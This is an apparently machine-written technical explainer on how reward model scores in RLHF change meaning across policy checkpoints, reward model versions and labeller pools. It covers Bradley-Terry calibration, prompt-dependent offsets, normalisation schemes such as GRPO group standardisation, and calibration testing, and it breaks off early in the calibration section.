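# Drift in the Meaning of Reward Model Scores Across Training and Model Versions

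## What a reward model score says and what can change its meaning

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is a single number. Developers train it on choices between answers, made by people or by other AI systems in their place, so that preferred answers get higher scores. They then use the scores to train a language model and to track its progress. If an earlier saved version of the language model averages 1.9 and a later one averages 2.4, developers will naturally conclude that people would prefer the later one's answers.

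That conclusion depends on the two scores meaning the same thing, which the way reward models are built doesn't guarantee. A score has no natural zero, and its unit depends on the people who supplied the choices. Score drift is a change in how a given score, or gap between scores, relates to human preference.

### The training loop

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising a language model against the reward model. The language model that writes the answers is usually called the policy. A checkpoint is a saved state of the policy at one point in its training.

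In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model that offered two answers at every turn, and to pick the more helpful and honest one. Each pick produced a preference pair, which is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from a second task, in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one.

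To train a scorer on such pairs, developers usually start from a language model. Kutalev and Markoff (2024) describe the standard method in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. The final layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced with a layer that has a single output. The model then takes the prompt and answer as text, and its output at the last position is the score.

Training then runs in a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. To keep the policy from wandering too far, developers subtract a penalty for distance travelled. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states the objective compactly: maximise

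average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is normally the policy's starting point and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it is the average of log(p/q) over the answers the current policy writes, where p is the probability the current policy gives an answer and q the probability the reference gave it. Suppose the reference chose evenly between two possible answers and the trained policy picks the first one 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. It measures the size of the move and carries no information about whether people would welcome it.

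### Scores as predicted choices

What ties a score to human preference is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r_A and r_B, it gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula fits the recorded choices. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is for each pair

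loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 when the two tie, and 1.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point lower.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from three assumptions: every answer has a fixed value, every labeller misjudges that value by some personal amount, and the difference between the misjudgements on two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. The formula sets the spread of that curve to a standard size, so the labellers' disagreement fixes the unit of the score. A gap of 1 is the difference in quality that makes labellers split 73 to 27. If the same labellers' misjudgements had been spread twice as widely, the scores of the same two answers would be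 half as far apart.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that a recorded choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. A typical pair gets a single label, so nobody has observed a 73% win rate for any particular pair. The reward model infers its gap from other pairs, and the percentage is a prediction about similar pairs as a group. The formula doesn't guarantee calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed win rates, so calibration has to be tested.

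### The constant that training leaves open

The formula contains scores only as a difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, give a short proof of what follows. Take any reward model r(x, y), with x the prompt and y the answer, and any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Define a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers to one prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

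For any two answers to the same prompt, r and r′ give the same score gap, so they also give the same predicted win rate, loss and pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score). No amount of pairwise data is enough to distinguish them. This is why, in Kutalev and Markoff's example, a very good answer to one prompt may score 1 while a mediocre answer to another scores 100. It is also why Bai and colleagues call raw scores "not directly meaningful" and look at differences.

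Kutalev and Markoff add that the gaps themselves may be on different scales for different prompts, 1,000 on one and 1 on another. That is a different sort of problem. If labellers split 73 to 27 on some class of pairs, a gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58 on them and a gap of 2 gives 0.66, so training pulls the gap back towards 1. Where scales differ between prompts for no reason in the labels, the reward model has fitted the data badly, and better data could in principle repair it. For c(x) pairwise data offers no repair. (Reward models that developers train on absolute ratings, say helpfulness from 0 to 4, are less free: their loss penalises a shift away from the average rating for the prompt.)

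When two checkpoints, P and Q, answer the same prompts and one reward model scores all the answers, the difference between their mean scores is the average over prompts of r(x, Q's answer) − r(x, P's answer). The term c(x) cancels exactly in each of these differences, whatever its size.

The constant c(x) no longer cancels when the two checkpoints answer different prompts. Suppose c is 0 for cooking questions and 3 for legal ones, and both checkpoints write answers that would score 1 without the constant. If P gets only cooking questions and Q gets an equal mix of the two, P averages 1.0 and Q averages 2.5, and the difference of 1.5 comes entirely from the prompts. Switching reward models causes a similar problem because the new model has its own constants. If the old model scores P and the new one scores Q, the difference between their average scores includes the average of c_new(x) − c_old(x),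 even on identical prompts. Rescoring both sets of answers with the new model removes this term.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ranked five small language models by mean reward model score, first on a common set of 356 prompts and then in twenty trials that gave the models different mixes of those prompts, divided by length or topic. The ranking changed in 0 to 12 of the twenty trials, depending on the reward model. Some of those changes may be genuine, because a language model can be better at short questions than at long ones, and some may be sampling noise. Mean scores by prompt length give more direct evidence of an offset. All seventeen scorers they checked gave lower mean scores to answers on the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human helpfulness ratings did not clearly differ between the two halves.

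A fixed cut-off also transfers poorly between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of a dataset kept a tolerable 26 to 35% in the other half. In a related dataset, it kept 46 to 60% for five of six reward models. Part of that increase may reflect better answers, since they come from a different source.

Subtracting the constants as if they were noise would still be a mistake. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the mean score of reference answers to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of a pool of answers. The average human rating of the kept answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale of 0 to 4 for all six reward models, including the three trained only on pairwise choices. The raw offsets evidently held some information about which prompts had drawn good answers, although the pairwise loss never required it. Any method of normalisation,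 which shifts or rescales scores to a chosen zero point and spread, has to account for this information.

### From score gap to win rate and Elo

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two answers' scores differ by 1, people should pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731.

Researchers often restate such figures as Elo points, after the rating system for chess players. Elo ratings also have meaning only as differences: a lead of D points predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). That is the same curve in another unit, and setting the two expressions equal gives D = (400/ln 10) × gap, or about 174 Elo points for each point of score. Bai and colleagues use this conversion. (They print the win-rate formula without the minus sign, so the Elo difference in it has to be the opponent's lead.)

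| Score gap | Predicted win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

The curve flattens quickly. The first point of gap is worth 23 percentage points and the third only 7.

Bai and colleagues call win fractions, Elo scores and reward model scores conceptually interchangeable, which is right for a single pair of answers but not for averages. Suppose checkpoint Q scores 4 points higher than P on one prompt and 2 points lower on another. The mean gap of 1 point converts to a 73% win rate for Q, but the predicted win rates on the two prompts are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. Predicting how often people will prefer Q therefore requires converting each gap to a win rate before averaging.

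### Three sources of drift

The meaning of a score can change when the policy changes, when developers replace the reward model, or when labelers change their standard.

If only the policy changes, the scoring function stays the same and the same answer always gets the same score. But the reward model was fitted to choices between certain kinds of answers, and training moves the policy towards other kinds, on which the reward model can predict human preferences much less well. Kutalev and Markoff first trained a reward model on answers from a mixture of other language models, including GPT-4 and Llama. On answers from their own model, it agreed with human labellers 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This mismatch was there from the start, so it was not drift, but a policy that moves far enough from the answers the reward model was trained on creates the same situation.

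Developers routinely replace reward models, and Bai and colleagues did so roughly every week in the last phase of their project. A new reward model has new constants, and it can also rank answers differently even when it is trained with the same configuration. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with an unchanged configuration, and the copies ranked 15 to 19% of answer pairs differently. Language models that grade answers in text have the same problem. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that the share of papers a judge would accept differed by 43 to 79 percentage points between versions of the judge, even though the papers were the same. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to version thresholds and normalisation schemes together with the reward model.

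Changes in the people who compare the responses are the hardest to check. Bai and colleagues say their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved in quality. They also found smaller Elo differences between their early models than in a previous experiment. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but mention that workers used to better models may have come to expect more.

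Two studies tested how far people's standards move by asking the same people to judge the same items again, though neither used chatbot answers. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate one research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The mean rating rose by 0.44 on a scale of 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). Test–retest reliability was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Individual ratings were therefore quite inconsistent, but the evidence for a common shift was weak. Between the two rounds, the team had tuned an idea-selection system to the first ratings, and its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. Since that change could be due to chance, the result suggests, but does not prove, that shifting standards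 produced the apparent improvement. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When asked about the same patients again, people changed their choice 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard.

Pairwise labels give some protection here, because a labeller who grows more generous towards everything still picks the same winner. A uniform rise in ratings, of the kind Zhang and colleagues looked for, therefore cannot enter the data. Changes in how carefully labellers work, or in the criteria they use, can still affect the labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes care with a factor in the Bradley–Terry formula that is 1 for a fully committed labeller and 0 for one who labels at random. At 0.5, a true gap of 2 would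 show up as a gap of 1. In the experiments of *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people who graded outputs revised their criteria as they went, because they saw things in the outputs that they had not thought of. If preference labellers do the same, a policy that starts to write new kinds of answers may well change their standards, and the sources of drift would not be independent.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the makers of the widely used datasets rarely asked the same person about the same output twice. We therefore don't know how stable the labellers' judgements were for most real preference data.

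### Four kinds of change

Drift takes one or more of four forms, whatever its source. Suppose three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, start with scores of 3, 2 and 0, and people prefer A to B 73% of the time throughout.

| | What happens | A | B | C | Predicted rate at which A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 73% |
| Origin change | All scores move up or down together | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 73% |
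| Scale change | All gaps stretch or shrink by one factor | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 88% |
| Order change | Some pairs swap places | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 27% |
| Resolution loss | Answers of different quality get nearly the same score | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 52% |

Shifting the origin of the scores does not affect the choice among these three answers, but it invalidates a fixed threshold and any comparison of an old score with a new one. If the shift varies by prompt, it is the constant c(x) again, and it can change the ranking of answers pooled across prompts without changing the ranking within each prompt.

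Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to get the order right, because any transformation that preserves order leaves the best answer unchanged. A change of scale is therefore harmless when picking the best of several answers, but it does affect training. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty coefficient β, so the policy will move further from its starting point even though β is unchanged. The predicted win rate of 88% in the table is also wrong.

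Labels can change the order of scores even when the majority of labellers is right about every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is best, B second and C worst. Labellers prefer A to B about 60% of the time, A to C about 60%, and B to C about 88%, because B's advantage over C is easy to spot and A's merits take effort to see. No single set of scores reproduces all three rates, and the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A because B's high win rate against C raises its score. If labellers paid equal attention to every comparison, the scores would only stretch or shrink, so a shift in what labellers notice easily can reverse a ranking. Xing also shows how poor resolution arises. Labels near 50–50 may mean that two answers are equally good or that the difference between them is large but hard to see, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives a small score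 gap in both cases.

Replacing a reward model can change the origin, scale and order of its scores all at once. *RewardVerse* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated video, compares a scorer before and after training. The scorer's mean bias fell from +0.610 to +0.164, the standard deviation of its scores grew from 0.457 to 1.332, and its rank correlation with the reference ratings rose from 0.222 to 0.458. These changes were improvements, but they also meant that a score one point above the average went from being more than two standard deviations above it to only three quarters of one.

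With a fixed reward model, a given answer's score never changes, so the four forms describe changes in how scores relate to people's preferences. For example, the scale has changed if a score gap of 1 goes with a 73% win rate on early checkpoints and 60% on later ones.

Some measures of drift, by design, miss some of these changes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes rescoring a fixed set of answers and reporting one minus the correlation between the new and old scores. In the table above, this measure is 0.21 for the order change, 0.04 for the resolution loss, and exactly zero for the origin and scale changes. It is also zero whenever the reward model stays fixed, however far the policy has moved, because the same answers keep getting the same scores.

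## Setting the zero point and scale of the scores

Pairwise training leaves the zero point of the scores open, so developers usually choose one themselves, and many choose a unit as well. Most of the methods have the same form:

normalised score = (raw score − m) / s

Here m is the mean of a set of scores and s is their standard deviation, or 1 if the developers only want to move the zero point. Anyone comparing checkpoints needs to know which answers' scores were used to compute m and s, and whether m and s change during training.

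### Standardising a learned reward

Researchers were standardising reward model scores before they used reward models to train chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They gave the learned rewards a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because the choices did not determine where zero should be. They also trained several reward models on resampled choices and standardised each one before averaging them. Without that step, a model whose scores spread three times as widely as the others' would have had three times as much influence on the average.

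In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the standardisation every 100,000 steps, setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 0.05 over all the clips labelled so far. They found 0.05 by trial and error, and report that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

They also call that scale arbitrary, which is nearly true of their experiments, where most labels came from a program that preferred whichever clip earned more game reward. If a labeller never makes a mistake, the Bradley–Terry fit has no natural unit, because widening the score gaps between correctly ranked clips always improves the fit. Human labellers disagree, which gives the scores a unit, and dividing by the standard deviation discards that unit.

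At any one moment, standardising preserves the order of the scores and the relative size of the gaps between them, but scores from different times aren't comparable if the clips used to compute the mean m and standard deviation s keep changing. In Ibarz and colleagues' set-up, new clips came from a player that was still learning. A clip one standard deviation above the mean scores 0.05. Once better clips have raised the mean by one standard deviation, the same clip scores 0. This is a sensible way to keep training stable while the reward model changes, but the scores are a poor record of progress.

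### Fixing the zero at known answers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scaled reward model scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on answers from the initial language model, before any reinforcement learning. They kept this reference fixed even in runs where they retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in, each time with a fresh output layer. After each retraining, a score of 2 still meant two standard deviations above the average score of the initial model's answers, and a given penalty coefficient β had roughly the same effect.

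Standardisation also removes the fixed relationship between score gaps and predicted win rates. Suppose an early reward model has learned little, so its raw scores on those answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, while a later model's have a standard deviation of 1. After standardisation, a gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 62% under the early model and 73% under the later one. The later model separates answers more confidently, but the normalised scores don't show this. Ziegler and colleagues measured progress separately by sending labellers answers from both the initial and the current policy throughout training and recording how often the current one won.

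Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) moved only the zero point in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. After training a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, they shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The shift left the differences between scores unchanged, so they kept their Bradley–Terry meaning. A positive average score for a policy means that the reward model rates its summaries above the human ones on average. People can check this by comparing the summaries directly. In the team's evaluation, labellers preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the same references 61% of the time. Where a stable set of reference answers exists, shifting the zero point is a better default than full standardisation.

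Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues describe subtracting a single mean reward computed over the whole dataset. This leaves the differences between the prompts' constants unchanged, so it is weaker than setting the mean reward to zero for every prompt, which is how *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes earlier work.

### Subtracting the mean on a held-out set

In an appendix, Bai and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from different preference models (their name for reward models). They instead score several thousand held-out samples with each model and subtract that model's mean score on those samples from all its scores.

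Subtracting a reward model's mean score on a held-out set removes any overall shift in origin without changing the differences between scores. The mean can be estimated precisely: with a standard deviation of 1.2 and 4,000 independent samples, its standard error is about 0.02. Anyone who plots two reward models on one axis should at least make this correction, using the same held-out set for both. Bai and colleagues apologise that plots in different sections of their paper may use different held-out sets, so a reader can't assume that a score of 1 means the same thing in each plot.

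Subtracting the mean gives reward models' scores the same zero point but not the same scale. Bai and colleagues call reward models with equal means "directly comparable" in one figure, where they measure accuracy on pairs in which both answers score above a threshold. But if one model's scores are more spread out, more of its answers will generally score above a threshold set higher than the mean. In another figure, they plot the scores of policies of different sizes and find that the scores rise more steeply under larger reward models. They infer that larger reward models are better at distinguishing policies. They may well be right, since a reward model that predicts choices better should learn larger score gaps, but a wider scale alone would also make the line steeper.

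### One checkpoint, three readings

The choice of zero point and scale can greatly affect how scores compare, as an invented example shows. A developer scores one checkpoint with an old reward model and then with its replacement, and the averages are 1.9 and 3.2, respectively. On a shared held-out set, the old model has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the new one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

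| Treatment | Old reward model | New reward model | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1.9 | 3.2 | Rise |
| Mean removed | 2.5 | 1.7 | Fall |
| Mean removed, then divided by standard deviation | 2.08 | 2.13 | No change |

The agreement in the last row may be an accident, so it doesn't show that the row is correct, even though the checkpoint is the same in both columns. Suppose the held-out answers respond to the same prompts as the checkpoint's answers. A lead of 2.5 points over another answer predicts a 92% win rate, and a lead of 1.7 predicts 85%. The two reward models then give different predictions of how strongly people would prefer this checkpoint's answers, and dividing by the standard deviations hides that difference. Human choices could show which prediction is closer.

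The standard deviations may also differ for a reason unrelated to preference. If the developer calculates them over all prompts together, they include the spread of the prompt constants. Suppose that in both models, the scores of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8, but only the old model's prompt constants vary, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The old model's overall standard deviation is then √(0.8² + 0.9²), or about 1.2. Dividing its scores by 1.2 makes the differences between answers to the same prompt smaller than the new model's, although they were equally large before scaling. Calculating the standard deviation within each prompt avoids this, but it requires several answers per prompt.

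Suppose the two scores came from different checkpoints, an earlier one scored by the old reward model and a later one scored by the new. The developer could use the same six numbers to report progress, decline or stagnation, depending on how they treated the scores. They should therefore choose the treatment before anyone sees the result, and report the raw scores, the means, the standard deviations and which held-out set they used. Rescoring both checkpoints with one reward model would be even better.

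### Centring during reward model training

Developers can also build the zero point into the reward model. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (mean score of all answers in the batch)²

The batch contains the chosen and rejected answers for many prompts, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers call this batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, and they intend it to restrain extreme scores as well as set the zero point. A score is the product of the model's internal representation of the answer and a final layer of weights. They found that ordinary training makes the size of those representations vary more and more, and they attribute overconfident scores on unfamiliar answers to this growing variation.

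How the penalty would do this is less clear than they suggest. As written, it is zero for a batch with scores of +10 and −10, so it constrains the average of the scores but not their spread. In the gradient they give, the strength of the pull on each answer depends on that answer's own score. That is the gradient of a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores, which would constrain each score separately.

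The measured effects are mixed. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, the strongest setting raised accuracy on hard pairs, which differ subtly, from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy was nearly unchanged (70.1% and 70.0%). Hong and colleagues then trained a small policy against a reward model with a milder setting. Its answers averaged 1,337 units of length, compared with 2,180 for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 9.0%, compared with 8.4%. They report this in their abstract as a 7% increase, which is the relative change. The absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points.

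They also tried building the scale into the loss by dividing each score gap by √(chosen score² + rejected score²). This did worse in all their tests. One likely reason is that the ratio can never exceed √2, so the model can't predict a win rate above about 80%, however clear the preference is.

Centring scores during training changes the order of some answers, as the accuracy figures show, whereas subtracting the mean afterwards does not. It produces a different reward model, so it has to be evaluated as a training method. A score of zero then corresponds roughly to the average answer in that model's training data. Two such models trained on different data still have different zero points, so comparing their scores still requires subtracting each model's mean on a shared set of answers.

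### Standardising within a batch or group

Reinforcement learning algorithms have their own reasons to normalise. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its advantage, which is the score minus a baseline. Any baseline b that is the same for all answers to a prompt leaves the average update unchanged. The policy's probabilities π(y) always sum to 1, so

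average of b × ∇log π(y) = b × ∇(sum of π(y)) = b × ∇1 = 0

The baseline affects how noisy the updates are. If every answer scores about 100, the algorithm tries to raise the probability of whichever answers it samples, and these effects cancel out only over many samples. With the mean subtracted, it immediately makes better answers more likely and worse ones less likely. Scale also matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that very large advantages make the updates too aggressive and tiny ones make them vanish.

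*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a common method, which takes a batch of answers from the current policy, subtracts their mean score and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. It credits the idea to Ziegler and colleagues, but they used answers from the initial model. Because the current policy changes during training, the zero point and unit change too.

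Standardising each batch of scores gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the batch average stays at 0 whether the policy is improving, stuck or getting worse. For example, if three answers score 0, 1 and 2 early in training and three score 5, 6 and 7 late in training, both batches become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Developers who want a record of how scores changed have to log the raw scores before standardising them.

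The algorithm needs a zero point that moves with the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses the idealised case, in which the baseline is the policy's current average score. An answer that scores 2 has a positive advantage when the policy averages 1 and a negative advantage when it averages 3, even though the answer is no worse. Comparing answers with the current average is right for choosing the next update but useless for measuring how far the policy's scores have risen over training.

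Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, makes the comparison narrower still. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning methods for reasoning, sets out the formula. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean replaces the separate neural network that other algorithms train to estimate a baseline. The mean also contains the prompt's constant c(x), so subtracting the mean from each answer's score removes the constant exactly. The difference shows how an answer compares with the others for that prompt, but not whether the whole group was good or bad.

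Dividing by the group's standard deviation is harder to defend, because near-ties then produce updates as large as real differences do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Standardisation turns both into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In the paper's diagnostic run, subtracting the mean without dividing led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward.

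Noise in the scores makes the standardised update less accurate, especially when the scores for a prompt are close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the update's error that is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores within a prompt. If the spread is a tenth as wide and the noise is the same, the limit is a hundred times higher. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that, with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, removing the step of dividing by the standard deviation improved both the win rates and the diversity of the answers. With sparse, noise-free rewards, that step made little difference.

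When rewards are only pass or fail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes what training maximises. Let p be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. This weights a small gain in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, weights all gains equally.

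Dropping the division is risky when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) describes a small model trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, standard GRPO got the format right 76% of the time, compared with 0% without the division and 81% when each reward was standardised separately before being combined. Subtracting the group mean is usually enough with a single graded and noisy reward model, but several rewards on different scales need a common unit before they are added.

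### Scoring against a reference answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a unit from the Bradley–Terry formula itself. For each prompt they choose a reference score r_ref and train the policy on

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which the Bradley–Terry model uses to convert a score gap into a win rate. If r_ref is the score of an actual answer, u is therefore the logarithm of the predicted probability that people prefer the new answer to that one. Both scores are for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. No stock reply would work for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting policy and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as r_ref.

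The transformation preserves the order of answers to a prompt, but it shrinks score differences between answers well above the reference. For example, if two answers would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, their raw scores differ by 2.3. With a penalty weight of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better answer relative to the other by 10, while training on u multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues intend this effect, because they doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart and would rather the policy improved its poor answers.

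In experiments, the transformed scores gave higher win rates than raw scores at every distance from the starting policy, measured with both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. Neither part of the method helped on its own. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because a constant for each prompt doesn't affect which policy is optimal. Using the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than raw scores, because how good a response must be to score zero varies by prompt.

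The transformation also gives separate reward models a common unit. Suppose one answer beats its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw score leads over the references both total 4.4. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the sum of an answer's u values is the log-probability that it is good in both respects. That probability is 1.8 times as high for the first answer as for the second.

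u is an awkward record of progress because it approaches zero once most answers are good. The probability inside the logarithm is more useful, because its average over prompts is the predicted win rate against the reference. The reference answers have to stay the same, and every new reward model has to rescore them, because a percentile estimated from an old reward model's scores will not carry over.

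### Labelled quality thresholds

All these methods derive the zero and the unit from scores that came out of a reward model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add outside information. Their reward model gives each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which represents disagreement about its quality. The predicted win rate is

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

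where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The purpose is to keep disagreement apart from quality, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model merges into a single gap.

Like any reward model trained only on pairs, this one has no fixed zero point. Because it also learns a standard deviation s for each score r, it has no fixed unit either. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number leaves all the predictions unchanged. For example, scores of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict the same choices as scores of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10.

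Fang and colleagues prove that two quality thresholds settle both questions. Each answer in an extra dataset gets two yes-or-no labels, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Call the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the normal-curve values for the probabilities of exceeding them. Then z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s, which gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

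If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer has an 84% chance of counting as acceptable and a 50% chance of counting as good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so s and r are both 2. Because the labels apply to single answers, they also determine the constant for each prompt, which pairwise choices cannot do.

Existing preference datasets often lack such labels. Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model or with a language model as judge, and placed the thresholds at a low and a matching high percentile of the resulting scores. A "good" answer is therefore one that scored highly with that scorer relative to the other answers in that dataset. Percentiles taken from a later dataset with better answers would give higher thresholds. To keep the zero point stable across versions, developers would need to use the same threshold definitions each time, and preferably have people apply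 them.

A reward model trained on the MultiPref dataset with labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it scored slightly lower than the Bradley–Terry model (58.2% compared with 59.3%). When trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, it did better on both benchmarks. Part of the gain probably comes from the extra information about the answers in DeepSeek's labels, because pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the zero point or the overall unit. The method suits developers who are training a new reward model, can obtain absolute labels, and need a meaningful cut-off.

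### What normalisation cannot repair

Subtracting a fixed number m from the scores and dividing by a fixed positive number s never changes their order. If a new reward model scores answer B above answer A to the same prompt and people prefer A, no choice of m and s will correct the error, even with a separate m for each prompt. Rescaling can't restore lost resolution either, because dividing by a small s magnifies the noise by the same factor as the gaps between scores.

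A single unit cannot make score gaps of every size accurate. Bai and colleagues point out that if A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, the implied lead of 4 may overstate how often people prefer A to C, even when both 2-point gaps are accurate. Shrinking the scale to correct the 4-point gap would then make the 2-point gaps too small.

Two reward models can also have the same mean, spread and share of misranked pairs and still train policies of different quality, because some errors do more damage than others. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model of training, a wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's initial average, but an inflated score on a poor answer can hold the policy back for a long time. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can help by steering the policy away from it.

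m and s describe a reward model's scores on the held-out or reference answers. So if the policy starts to write a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, the normalised score rises just as the raw score does.

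## Testing whether score gaps predict human choices

Developers have to compare the reward model's predictions with human choices to find out whether people still agree with the scores, because rescaling can't show this. For pairs with a score gap of 1, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident about such pairs, and if they choose it 85% of the time, the model is underconfident.

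### From labelled pairs to a calibration error

The test uses pairs of answers left out of the reward model's training. People pick the better answer in each pair, and the reward model scores both. The tester converts each score gap to a predicted win rate for the higher-scoring answer, groups pairs with similar predictions, and counts how often people picked the higher-scoring answer in each group. Plotting the observed rates against the predicted ones gives a reliability curve, which follows the diagonal if calibration is perfect.

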